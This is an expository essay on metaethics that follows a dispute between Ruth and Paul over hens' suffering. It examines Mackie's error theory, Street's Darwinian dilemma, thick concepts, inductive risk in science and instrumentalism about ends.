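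Some critics reply that societies share basic principles but apply them in different circumstances, or with different beliefs about the facts. Nearly every society restricts killing and lying, for example. The hardest cases for these critics are disagreements like Ruth and Paul's, which persist even when both sides agree on the facts. The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for such a disagreement when he studied Hopi ethics in the 1940s. Hopi children sometimes kept birds on strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and the adults he asked saw little wrong with it. Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, and found none. His findings suggest that basic disagreements about value exist, though one researcher could easily have missed a relevant belief.

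Even a basic disagreement doesn't show that neither side is right. Philosophers have disagreed about objective values since the Greek sophists, and if lasting disagreement meant there was no fact, there would be no fact about whether Mackie was right. Mackie could answer that philosophers disagree because the question is hard, whereas people disagree about monogamy because of how they live. The argument therefore depends on how we explain each disagreement, not on how much disagreement there is. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) examines several arguments of this type and concludes that some clearly fail and that others raise challenges realists may well be able to meet.

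### The argument from queerness

Mackie put more weight on his argument from queerness, by which he meant strangeness. Harvard University's *Lecture 2* (2018) compares it to the case against phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in. If phlogiston existed, everything flammable would store it and release it when burning. Nothing fits that description, so there is no phlogiston. On the usual reading, Mackie argues in the same way:

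1. If moral values existed, they would be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing is objectively prescriptive.
3. So moral values do not exist.

A requirement is objectively prescriptive if it applies to people regardless of what they want, and its authority doesn't come from any person or custom. Someone who says "Go to bed now" usually assumes that the listener wants a good night's sleep, and should withdraw the advice if the listener doesn't. But nobody would withdraw "Don't murder children" on learning that the listener enjoys murdering them.

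According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, Mackie accepted some demands that apply regardless of what people want. The rules of chess, for example, forbid a player to move a rook diagonally even if the player wants to. Mackie even allowed that a stranger's agony can give me a reason to help when I have no desire to. But he thought such reasons depend on what he called an institution, a practice that people maintain by how they think and behave, and logic doesn't require anyone to join one. On this view, Ruth might be right to tell Paul that he has a reason to help the hens if she is speaking from within such a practice, but she would be wrong to add that he would have that reason even if no such practice existed.

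Mackie gave two illustrations of what objective values would have to be like, and they support different versions of the argument. Plato thought that anyone who came to know the Form of the Good would pursue it, whatever else they wanted. If being objectively prescriptive means moving people in this way, it is easy to believe that nothing is objectively prescriptive. But it is harder to believe that moral values would have to move people in this way, because Paul might sincerely judge that the suffering is bad and still not care. Mackie's other illustration comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke, who thought that some situations call for certain actions, whether or not anyone feels moved. This fits ordinary moral talk better. But now the premise that nothing is objectively prescriptive needs more support, since non-naturalists believe that some situations do call for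 certain responses.

*The Argument from Queerness* explains that Mackie objected to objective values because they would be strange in a way that has no counterpart in a scientific picture of the world. Strangeness alone wouldn't count against them, because black holes are strange too. We understand what it is for a person to demand something, but not what it would be for a universe without a mind to do so. Mackie thought that a God who gave commands could remove the mystery, though he didn't believe in one. Non-naturalists can reply that a reason need not be a demand. Wet pavements give you a reason to believe that it has rained, even though nobody has demanded that you believe it.

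Mackie also asked why supervenience should hold, given that the farm's badness doesn't follow by logic alone from the facts about the hens. Some philosophers reply that mental states depend on the brain in a similar way. *The Argument from Queerness* argues that this comparison is weak, because we can at least imagine minds that don't depend on matter. Value seems more tightly tied to the descriptive facts, so non-naturalists have more to explain.

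The other part of Mackie's argument concerns knowledge. Nobody can see, hear or touch the badness of suffering, so he thought we could detect it only with a faculty unlike our ordinary ways of knowing things, and he saw no reason to think we have one. A common reply is that nobody senses the truths of logic either, and that people may recognise the badness of pain as they recognise the starting points of a proof. This makes moral knowledge less mysterious, but a claim that seems obvious can be false, and error theorists can explain why people are so sure of their values. Mackie suggested that people project their moral feelings onto the world, much as someone disgusted by a fungus may come to think that foulness is a quality of the fungus itself.

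In *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, Berker (2019) argues that this usual reading is mistaken. By Berker's count, Mackie says 46 times in the relevant chapter that there are no *objective* values, but never that there are no moral values. Mackie calls his view subjectivism, and he spends the second half of the book working out which moral principles to adopt, which Gilbert Harman compared to proving that God doesn't exist and then asking whether He is wise and loving. Berker thinks Mackie believed that moral values exist but that people make them, so the only error is to believe that they are objective. Berker admits that some evidence points the other way, such as Mackie also calling himself a moral sceptic. On the usual reading, Ruth says something untrue when she calls the suffering bad. Berker's reading allows that she may be right, but not that the suffering would be bad whatever anyone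 cared about.

### Do people think morality is objective?

Mackie's first premise is about what people mean by moral words, so psychologists can help test it. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) asked students whether statements about science, ethics, social conventions and taste were true, false or matters of opinion. They then told each student that another person disagreed, and asked whether one of them must be mistaken or both could be right. On average, the students treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and as much more objective than statements about conventions or taste. But their answers varied greatly with the issue. They were far more likely to treat the wrongness of firing a gun into a crowd as a fact than to treat any claim about abortion as one.

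In 2011 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that people's answers also depend on who they imagine disagreeing. Their participants usually said that two people from the same culture couldn't both be right about a moral question. They were less sure when one of the two came from an isolated warrior society, and even less sure when one was an extraterrestrial with a very different psychology.

Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright (2020) worried that participants in earlier studies had misunderstood the questions. Someone who says both sides of a moral disagreement could be right might only mean that both are reasonable. They therefore explained the possible views and checked that people understood them before asking which was correct. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought moral truth depends on a person's own beliefs, on the culture's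 beliefs, or on both. In 2022 Pölzler, Lieuwe Zijlstra and Jacob Dijkstra asked about moral progress, knowledge and error instead. Most people did not consider these objective either, and a sample of philosophers and philosophy students gave similar answers.

If the newer results are right, Mackie may have exaggerated how far ordinary moral talk claims objectivity, and many people may not be making the error he described. But a person can treat morality as objective when condemning a murder and deny that it is when a researcher asks about the theory, and it isn't clear which response better shows what moral words mean. The samples were also mostly American or European. These studies can't test Mackie's second premise, which is about what exists.

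### Truths about reasons without extra objects

Some non-naturalists reject the question of where values could fit in the universe. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argues that there are irreducible truths about reasons, but that they don't require strange objects or properties to exist in some hidden part of reality. T. M. Scanlon develops a similar view in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). He divides claims into *domains*, such as science, mathematics and reasons, each with its own standards for settling questions. Mathematicians establish that there is a prime number between 10 and 12 by mathematical reasoning, and failing to find such an object in space would not refute them. Scanlon thinks we likewise settle whether someone has a reason to care about something by thinking carefully about reasons. Nothing in physics could conflict with the answer, because claims about reasons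 are not claims about what causes what.

One objection to Scanlon's principle is that it would count too many things as real. Enoch and McPherson (2016), in *What do you mean "This isn't the question"?*, imagine a consistent way of talking about magical elves, with its own standards. The elves live in a part of the universe that never affects ours, so nothing in science conflicts with claims about them. By Scanlon's principle, the elves seem to exist. Scanlon denies that witches exist because claims about witches conflict with science, but that reason doesn't apply to the elves. Enoch and McPherson also ask what makes something a domain, and why science should take priority when domains conflict. If some overall standard settles these questions, it looks like the general standard for existence that Scanlon hoped to avoid.

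We already take reasons seriously and have no use for the elves, but that doesn't explain why our talk of reasons describes something and talk of elves doesn't. Paul could accept domains and still object that the standards of reasoning about reasons might favour him. Scanlon would have Paul and Ruth each test their own judgements against one another until they fit together, and Paul's might fit together as well as Ruth's.

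### Electrons and decisions

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that non-naturalists should accept facts beyond the natural ones and argue for them. His *robust realism*, as McPherson and Plunkett summarise it, holds that ethical facts are irreducibly normative, that they don't depend on anyone's psychology, and that no other facts ground them. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), he accepts for the sake of argument Harman's complaint that such facts explain nothing we observe, then asks why being needed for explanation should matter so much.

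Nobody has ever seen an electron. Physicists believe in electrons because their best explanations require them. Enoch thinks this is a good reason because we can't reasonably give up trying to explain the world, and belief in electrons is indispensable to doing so. But we can't reasonably give up deciding what to do either. Suppose a student is choosing between law and philosophy. She isn't just waiting to see which desire turns out stronger, and she isn't picking at random, as she might pick one of two identical tins of soup. She is trying to work out which choice makes more sense. Enoch argues that she can't sincerely do this while believing that there is no answer to find. The argument then runs:

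1. We are justified in believing in whatever is indispensable to a project that we can't reasonably give up.
2. Deliberation, or thinking about what to do, is such a project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing in irreducibly normative truths.

Many critics reject the comparison with electrons. If electrons figure in the true explanation of a flash on a screen, then they exist, but there might be no normative truths even if a student can't deliberate without believing in them. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, also argues that scientists have a method for moving from what they observe to what best explains it, and that it is hard to find a similar method in deliberation. Enoch can answer that nothing guarantees that the world has good explanations either, so scientists too are trusting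 that their project isn't hopeless. In *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics* (2016), he maintains that his argument is in some respects safer than the similar argument for numbers. Enoch's reply has some force, but science has a long record of successful predictions, and deliberation has nothing comparable.

The third premise is doubtful too. The student may need to think that some choices suit what she most deeply cares about, but it isn't obvious that she needs truths that hold regardless of what she cares about. Clarke-Doane thinks that knowing normative facts isn't enough to settle what to do, and suggests that it may not be necessary either. Even if Enoch is right, his argument shows only that there are some truths about what to do. Paul may be looking for an answer when he deliberates about which eggs to buy, but the argument doesn't show that the answer involves the hens.

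### Companions in guilt

Another reply to Mackie is that his argument proves too much. If you see wet pavements and puddles, you have a reason to believe that it has rained. You have this reason even if you would rather not believe it, and even if no custom tells you to. It therefore seems to be just as objectively prescriptive as a moral reason. In *The Normative Web* (2007), the American philosopher Terence Cuneo argues as follows:

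1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, which are facts about what we have reason to believe.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, because it defends moral facts by pointing to respectable facts that face the same objection. Error theorists such as Mackie offer reasons to believe that there are no objective values, but if reasons for belief are too strange to exist, nobody has any reason to accept that conclusion.

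The philosopher Jonas Olson accepts most of this in *Moral Error Theory* (2014) but still defends the error theory. He distinguishes *reducible* reasons, which depend on someone's desires or on the rules of some activity, from *irreducible* ones, which don't. A chess player has a reducible reason not to move a rook diagonally. Likewise, someone who is reasoning has a reducible reason to accept what follows from their beliefs, because the rules of reasoning require it. Olson thinks no one has an irreducible reason to play chess, to reason or to believe anything.

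Olson argues that this doesn't defeat his own position. Puddles can be evidence of rain, in the sense that they make it more likely that it has rained, even if there is no irreducible reason to believe that it has. Arguments for the error theory can likewise be evidence for the theory. Someone who wants to believe the truth then has a reducible reason to accept the theory. If Cuneo says that nobody *ought* to believe the error theory, Olson can agree and still maintain that it is true.

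This answer is consistent, but it conflicts with most people's view that a man who ignores overwhelming evidence that his brakes have failed is making a mistake, even if he has no interest in the truth. Olson can say that the man's belief is false and that he will probably crash, but not that the man has an irreducible reason to change his mind.

An error theorist could instead deny that moral reasons are like reasons for belief. The philosopher Chris Heathwood suggests that when we say someone has reason to believe something, we may only mean that it is probably true given their evidence. Someone who said "It has almost certainly rained, but I have no reason to think so" would seem confused about the words. Paul doesn't seem confused in that way when he says "The hens are in agony, but I have no reason to help." If Heathwood is right, reasons for belief are no stranger than probabilities,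 and pointing to them doesn't defend moral reasons against Mackie.

Even if Cuneo's argument succeeds completely, Paul's position could still stand, because there might be irreducible reasons to believe what the evidence supports and to avoid contradicting oneself, but none to care about anyone's pain. *The Argument from Queerness* makes this point about companions-in-guilt arguments in general, which may show that objective reasons are possible without showing that any of them are moral.

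### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks why, if there are objective values, we should expect our beliefs about them to be true. Rosenberg used evolution to argue that nothing is right or wrong, whereas Street thinks there are truths about value and that they depend on our attitudes. She argues against the view that some truths about value hold independently of *all* our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

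Street begins with how natural selection influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. An animal with the opposite tendencies would walk off cliffs and attack its young, so it would leave few descendants. Selection acted directly on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's sense that it should groom a companion who has groomed it, rather than on considered judgements, which depend heavily on culture. Human judgements grew out of these tendencies. If we had evolved to live like lions, males might feel that they should kill another male's cubs, and if we had evolved like social insects, we might hardly value our own survival except as a help to the group. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculative, but she needs only their rough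 outline to be true.

Realists must then say how selection is related to the independent truths about value.

**If there is no relation** between the value facts and the way natural selection shaped our values, we would be right only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which is unlikely to get there. A realist may answer that people can correct their values by reasoning. Street replies that we have to rely on other values when we examine one, and if selection distorted them all, the values we check with are distorted too.

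**If there is a relation**, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the *tracking account* and argues that it is poor science. Her rival explanation, the *adaptive link account*, is that value judgements helped our ancestors by getting them to respond usefully to their circumstances, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove. Parents who thought they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants. This explanation works whether or not the judgement was true.

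Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. It is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent truths. It is also clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire or a predator may die, but irreducibly normative truths pose no such physical danger, so it is hard to see how noticing them could have helped. Finally, it explains more. People tend to favour members of their own group, which helped their ancestors' relatives and allies. A realist who thinks this bias is wrong can't explain it by saying our ancestors had noticed a truth. The tracking account also doesn't help explain why no society thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

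Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to tracking theories are flawed, but most realists have looked for another answer to Street's dilemma. Some naturalists avoid the dilemma because their theories aren't realist in Street's sense. On Railton's theory, for example, what is good for a person depends on what that person would want if fully informed.

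The dilemma also threatens Paul's judgement if he thinks it is objectively true that the suffering doesn't matter. Selection may well have made people indifferent to animals they eat. In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and the ethicist Peter Singer argued that concern like Ruth's escapes the dilemma, because selection would not have favoured equal concern for everyone's good, strangers included. They think people must have reached it by reason. But Ruth also has to believe that suffering is bad, and selection gave every animal with a nervous system like hers a strong dislike of its own pain.

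### Replying with a third factor

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), Enoch takes the challenge to be explaining why our beliefs about value would match the truths about it. When two things match, one may have caused the other, or some third factor may explain both. Ice creams and sunburn increase together because of hot weather. Enoch's third factor is the goodness of survival:

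1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection led people to value things that helped their ancestors survive.
3. Things that help people survive are, to that extent, good.
4. So natural selection led people to value things that are good.

On this account, the match between our beliefs and the truths about value isn't a coincidence, even though our ancestors never had to detect those truths. Enoch admits that some luck remains, since selection might have favoured something bad. But he thinks one small piece of luck is easier to accept than a separate coincidence for every value.

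Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, gives a similar argument that starts from pleasure. If pleasure is usually good, selection led us towards the truth by making us value things that please us. If it isn't, most of our values are probably mistaken, and realists should accept that. Either way, he argues, the dilemma poses no new problem for realists.

Street and others object that the third-factor reply begs the question. The dilemma casts doubt on all our value judgements, but the reply relies on one of them, that survival or pleasure is good. Defenders answer that we can't show that our eyesight is reliable without begging the question either, because everything we know about eyes and light depends on what people have seen. If we could never use a way of forming beliefs to check itself, we would have to doubt everything.

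The comparison with eyesight only partly works. Optics could have shown that our eyes mislead us, and it does show this about some illusions. A third-factor account is much less likely to reveal an error. Suppose an accident of history had convinced a tribe that purple things call for screaming. The tribe could say that seeing purple causes this conviction, that purple things really do call for screaming, and that the conviction is therefore reliable. So the reply may allow Ruth to keep believing that suffering is bad if she had good grounds to begin with, but it can't give Paul any grounds to start believing it.

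### The comparison with mathematics

If Street's argument refutes realism about values because truths about value play no part in the evolutionary story, a parallel argument threatens realism about numbers. Justin Clarke-Doane argued in a 2012 article that we can explain, without appealing to truths about numbers, why our ancestors gained from believing that one and one make two. Suppose that one lion goes behind a bush and then another does. An ancestor who thinks that no lions are there may walk over and be eaten. We can explain the ancestor's mistake by saying that there is a lion behind the bush and another lion behind the bush, without mentioning numbers.

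Clarke-Doane also asks what it means to say that our values could match the truth only by luck. This might mean that we would have had the same beliefs even if the truths had been different. But the basic truths of mathematics couldn't have been different, and most realists think the same about basic truths of value. It might also mean that we could easily have had different, and therefore false, beliefs. That depends on how easily evolution could have gone another way, and Street's examples of lions and social insects don't show that.

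Mathematicians can also answer the worry that people could easily have believed something else. There are several consistent geometries, and each may describe a different kind of space, so people who grew up with another geometry could have had true beliefs about another kind of space. A realist about value could likewise say that people with other values would have correctly described "ought-twin" instead of "ought". Everyone's beliefs would then be true, but Paul and Ruth would still have to decide which standard to live by.

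### What do philosophers believe?

David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 did. Of those who answered the question on moral realism, 62 per cent accepted it or leaned towards it, and 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. In the 2009 survey the figures were 56 and 28 per cent, but Bourget and Chalmers invited a wider range of philosophers in 2020, so the difference doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their mind. A more detailed question gave these results:

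| View | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

Constructivists hold that people make moral truths, for example through the principles they would agree to. The survey didn't define "moral realism", so some of the 62 per cent may have meant a view on which moral truths depend on people's attitudes. Even among those who meant that moral truths don't depend on attitudes, naturalists and non-naturalists disagree about what a moral fact is. Still, the figures show that Mackie's conclusion, on the usual reading, is a minority view among philosophers and that realism is not eccentric.

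The majority opinion of experts is good evidence when we have independent grounds to think they are reliable, as we do with engineers whose bridges stay up. Philosophers have no such record on values. If Street is right, the convictions that make realism attractive to so many of them have the same evolutionary history as everyone else's. The survey also had no question about hens, and one realist could side with Ruth while another sided with Paul.

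## Can facts be stated free of values?

In the story, Ruth and Paul agree on every descriptive fact about the shed and disagree only about its value. The story assumes that people can settle the facts before evaluating them. Some philosophers doubt this, because many ordinary descriptions seem to contain evaluations, and because scientists rely on values when they decide what to believe.

### What Weber asked of researchers

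In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that researchers should keep the facts they establish separate from their own judgement of whether those facts are satisfactory, a demand he called intrinsically simple. The facts include what other people value. An economist studying Ruth's county may report that most villagers think the cages are wrong, and explain how they came to think so, but should not present "the cages are wrong" as a finding.

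Weber complained that critics took him to be asking for much more than he was. He accepted that social scientists choose their problems because of what they and their culture care about. He was happy for them to argue for their politics in newspapers and at public meetings. He didn't want them to look for a middle way, since a compromise between two evaluations is no more scientific than either extreme. He thought lecturers should keep their own values out of the classroom, but he treated this as a separate question and admitted that his answer was a value judgement. He most disliked lecturers who pretended to be neutral and pushed a view by "letting the facts speak for themselves".

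Weber also thought that researchers could help people who disagree about values by working out which basic values lie behind their opinions, whether those values are consistent, and what acting on them would require. He illustrated the limits of this help with the example of a syndicalist, a kind of revolutionary trade unionist. An economist might show him that his strikes will fail and even set the workers back. But if he strikes to stay true to his convictions rather than to win, this doesn't show that he is wrong to strike. Weber concluded that science cannot determine whether anyone should be a syndicalist.

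Weber admitted that facts are difficult to separate from values in practice. If an economist writes that a farm is cruel, Weber would want to know whether this is a finding or an evaluation, and it seems to be both.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Bernard Williams called concepts like "cruel" *thick*. Thin concepts, such as "good", "wrong" and "ought", evaluate a thing but barely describe it. Thick ones, such as "brave", "generous" and "selfish", seem to both evaluate and describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that an act can't be selfish, however bad it is, unless the person puts themselves ahead of others to some degree. Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, gives the example of calling a child's teacher very cruel. The speaker has criticised the teacher, and needn't add that he is not a good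 one. Yet a historian can use the same word to explain events, by saying that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions.

Anyone who wants a sharp line between facts and values can try to separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word like "cruel". According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, Stevenson and Hare held that to call something cruel is to say that it has certain purely descriptive qualities and to express disapproval of it because of them.

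The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch argued against splitting thick concepts, and so did Williams and John McDowell. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If "cruel" splits in this way, then some description without value words picks out all the cruel things.
2. Someone who had no idea why people mind cruelty could learn that description and apply the word correctly to new cases.
3. Nobody could do this.
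4. So "cruel" does not split in this way.

The main evidence for the third step is that the obvious descriptions of cruelty fail. Hare seems to have had in mind something like "causing deep suffering". Putnam replies that surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics but were not usually cruel. He adds that someone who leads a gifted young person into debauchery, to stop them fulfilling their talent, is cruel even if the victim never feels pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* adds examples from Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to overlook a friend when sending out party invitations, but a painful spinal tap is not cruel. It is hard to say what the first three have in common without using the word "cruel".

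Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's work on rule-following. People can't tell from past examples of cruelty alone whether a new case is cruel. They apply the word correctly because they see the point of grouping the examples together, and with "cruel" that point seems to be evaluative.

But a person doesn't have to hold the outlook behind a word to use it. Putnam thinks people must once have shared the outlook to acquire the concept, but afterwards need only be able to imagine it. So Paul might use "cruel" as skilfully as Ruth does. He could walk round a farm neither of them had seen before, predict everything she would call cruel, and still not mind any of it.

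### Is the evaluation part of the meaning?

A more flexible way of splitting thick concepts avoids the argument. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, defend reducing them to thin concepts and descriptions, but allow evaluation to help determine what a thick word applies to. For example, a courageous act might be, roughly, one in which someone risks injury or death for something good enough to justify it. An outsider with only a description would misapply the word, because picking out courageous acts requires judging what is worth the risk. But the concept can still be split into a description and an evaluation, and the evaluation uses only the thin concept of goodness.

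Simon Blackburn denies that there are any thick concepts. He thinks there are only loaded words, which describe things and which people commonly use to convey an attitude towards them. Pekka Väyrynen still calls the words thick, but he too argues that the evaluation is not part of what they mean. Someone can say that Isolde is chaste and add that they have no view about whether chastity is good. It is much harder to cancel the contempt in an ethnic slur this way.

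Väyrynen also answers the argument about new cases. We may not be able to say what pains have in common across all creatures without using the word "pain", but "pain" is plausibly a descriptive word. So even if nobody can define "cruel" in other terms, it doesn't follow that the word is evaluative. This is a strong reply. It is harder to use "cruel" neutrally than "chaste", but Väyrynen could explain this by saying that many people no longer admire chastity, while hardly anyone approves of cruelty.

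Even if "cruel" has condemnation built into it, Paul can decline to use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia develops this point from Hare's reply to Foot's argument about the rude guest. If admitting the offence commits people to condemning the guest, then admitting that a dance is an overt sexual display commits them to condemning it as lewd. But plenty of people admit this about a dance without condemning it. Foot compared someone who refuses to use the word to a person who will talk of dried plums but not of prunes. The plums are still prunes, but people who avoid "lewd" usually object to the condemnation, not the description. Paul can likewise list the broken bones and the pain without calling the farm cruel.

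Williams did not think that thick concepts made values fully objective. As Putnam explains, Williams allowed that "Peter is cruel" can be true in the way that "Grass is green" is true, but he thought that both are true only from a certain perspective. He held that a description of the world independent of any perspective would use only the vocabulary of a perfected physics. Putnam objects that this standard excludes far too much, and quotes the economist Vivian Walsh, who pointed out that economists can't ignore a shade of green that customers refuse to buy. Putnam is right that the colour of grass is a fact. But Ruth thinks the suffering would be bad from *any* perspective, and a truth that holds only from hers would not establish that.

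### Values inside science

Putnam also finds values in sciences that seem to have nothing to do with ethics. Suppose a researcher discovers that hens in more crowded sheds break more bones. Her data fit the hypothesis that crowding causes broken bones, but they fit equally well with the hypothesis that crowding causes them now and will stop doing so next March. She will dismiss the second hypothesis without waiting for March, because it is needlessly complicated and fits badly with everything else she believes. Putnam calls simplicity, coherence and similar standards *epistemic values*, meaning values that guide people in deciding what to believe. From the early 1950s, the logical positivist Rudolf Carnap put most of his energy into trying to reduce the choice between hypotheses to an algorithm, but he did not succeed.

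A critic might say that the researcher isn't relying on a value, since she knows that nothing about bones changes in March. Putnam could answer that she learned this by preferring simple hypotheses in the past. He makes a similar point about people who say that simple, coherent theories have made better predictions. They are relying on records of past inquiries, and they use simplicity and coherence to decide which records to trust. He accepts that justifying these standards this way is circular, but thinks the justification is good enough for most of us.

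Like the "companions in guilt" argument, this defends ethics by comparing it with a field widely accepted as objective. If relying on values made a judgement subjective, physics would be subjective too. One could reply that epistemic values are special because they help us to describe the world correctly. Putnam agrees that they serve a different purpose from ethical values, but denies that only descriptions can be objective. He thinks that mathematical truths are objective even though they don't describe any objects. This is a fair answer to the argument that ethics can't be objective because it doesn't describe anything. But it isn't evidence that ethics *is* objective, since a liking for dry wine doesn't describe anything either, and it is subjective.

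Putnam accepts that facts and values differ, but objects to turning a useful distinction into an absolute dichotomy. For example, it is useful to distinguish "all bachelors are unmarried", which is true by definition, from "robins have feathers", which isn't. The positivists insisted that every truth in mathematics and physics must be of one kind or the other, although many seem to fit neither. An ordinary distinction doesn't have to cover every case. Putnam thinks that ethical judgements differ from other judgements much as judgements in chemistry differ from those outside it, and that this difference doesn't determine whether ethical judgements can be true or reasonable. Pigden makes a similar point about hedgehogs.

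### How sure is sure enough?

A preference for simple theories would not have troubled Weber, who wanted researchers to set aside their judgements about whether the facts were good or bad. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that ethical judgements of this sort are part of science as well. He was not impressed by the usual arguments, that people have to decide to do science at all, that they choose which problems to study, and that they have biases. Defenders of value-free science can reply that the first two decisions come before the science starts, and that good scientists try to overcome their biases. Rudner's own argument concerns what scientists do with their results:

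1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. The evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner argued that we should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. Philosophers now call this the argument from *inductive risk*. Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had tried to keep values out of science by separating how scientists discover a hypothesis from how they justify it. If Rudner is right, justifying a hypothesis also involves values.

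Some numbers show how it works. A laboratory is testing a new additive for hen feed, and *p* is the probability that the additive is poisonous. The farm could give a false alarm, by throwing away a harmless additive, or it could miss a poison. Suppose that missing a poison is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so that the costs are 99 and 1. Then:

- the expected cost of treating the additive as safe is 99 × *p*
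- the expected cost of treating it as poisonous is 1 × (1 − *p*)

The expected losses from treating the additive as safe and from treating it as poisonous are equal when *p*, the probability that it is poisonous, is 0.01. One should therefore treat it as poisonous once *p* passes 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, for instance, the expected loss is 1.98 from treating it as safe and 0.98 from treating it as poisonous.

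Suppose Ruth weighs the two mistakes that way. Paul minds only the expense of replacing the hens, and for him the two mistakes are equally bad, so his threshold is 50 per cent. If the tests put the probability that the additive is poisonous at 10 per cent, Ruth will treat it as poisonous and Paul will treat it as safe. They have the same evidence, and neither has made an arithmetic error. If accepting a hypothesis works as Rudner thinks, their terminal values have led them to disagree about a descriptive sentence.

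They can still agree that the probability is 10 per cent. Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report such probabilities and not accept or reject hypotheses at all. A scientist who declares a batch of polio vaccine free of active virus may not know whether a doctor will give it to a child or a vet to a pet monkey. Evidence good enough for the monkey may not be good enough for the child, so no single verdict will suit both. If the scientist reports only the probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

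Rudner had already argued that anyone who reports that the probability is 10 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 10 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and he admitted that the view doesn't match how scientists write. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them probabilities.

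In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that Rudner's argument had faults but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Steele argues that they can't avoid value judgements because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, an adviser might have to call a risk either "low" or "moderate". If the evidence puts it near the boundary, she has to consider which error would be worse. The argument is less convincing where nobody has to act on the result. Bruce Wavell objects that Rudner's reasoning applies to hypotheses accepted for medical or social purposes, not to those accepted purely to advance knowledge.

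### Mixed, but different in kind

People can often tell what values and evidence each contributed to a result. Ruth's decision about the additive depends on *p*, which comes from the evidence, and on the 99, which comes from what she cares about. More tests could change *p*. A vet could tell her more about what the poison does to hens, but she would still have to decide how much that matters. Thick words may be harder to separate into fact and value, but two things can be inseparable and still be different. For example, every triangle anyone draws has both a shape and a size, and these are different properties.

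The entanglement of facts and values does undermine one argument that values can't be reasoned about, which is that science is rational only because it is free of them. Putnam complains that people say "that's a value judgement" to end a discussion, and he is right that the discussion needn't end there.

But the values that guide inquiry don't determine what we should want for its own sake. Paul's beliefs about the shed can be as simple, coherent and well supported as Ruth's. If he cares about the truth, he has a reason to test the additive properly and report the result honestly, but he can do both without minding whether the hens die.

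## Can reason criticise a terminal value?

Ruth wants the hens' suffering to stop and has no further reason to give. Paul can't say why it leaves him cold. Many people think no argument could take them any further, because of what it would take to justify an end:

1. To justify wanting something, a person has to name a further end that it serves.
2. With a terminal value, there is no further end to name.
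3. So nobody can justify a terminal value, and nobody can show that one is mistaken either.

This regress argument leads naturally to the doctrine, described in Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001), that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper finds this hard to believe. If someone lived only to howl at the moon or count blades of grass, a psychiatrist might call them ill, but on this doctrine nobody could call the aim itself unreasonable.

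The first premise is the doubtful one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) points out that someone's reason for reading a book is usually that it is witty or explains something, and that their reason for helping a stranger may be that he needs help. The book's wit makes it worth reading, and is not a further goal that reading it brings about. So someone can answer "Why do you want that?" without naming a further end, as Ruth does when she answers that the cages hurt the hens.

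A follower of Hume can accept this and say that wit gives people a reason to read only if they enjoy wit. Parfit agrees that some reasons depend on what a person enjoys or wants. If I don't want to know what caused the First World War, the fact that a book explains it gives me no reason to read the book. The dispute is about whether *all* reasons are like this, and the regress argument assumes an answer.

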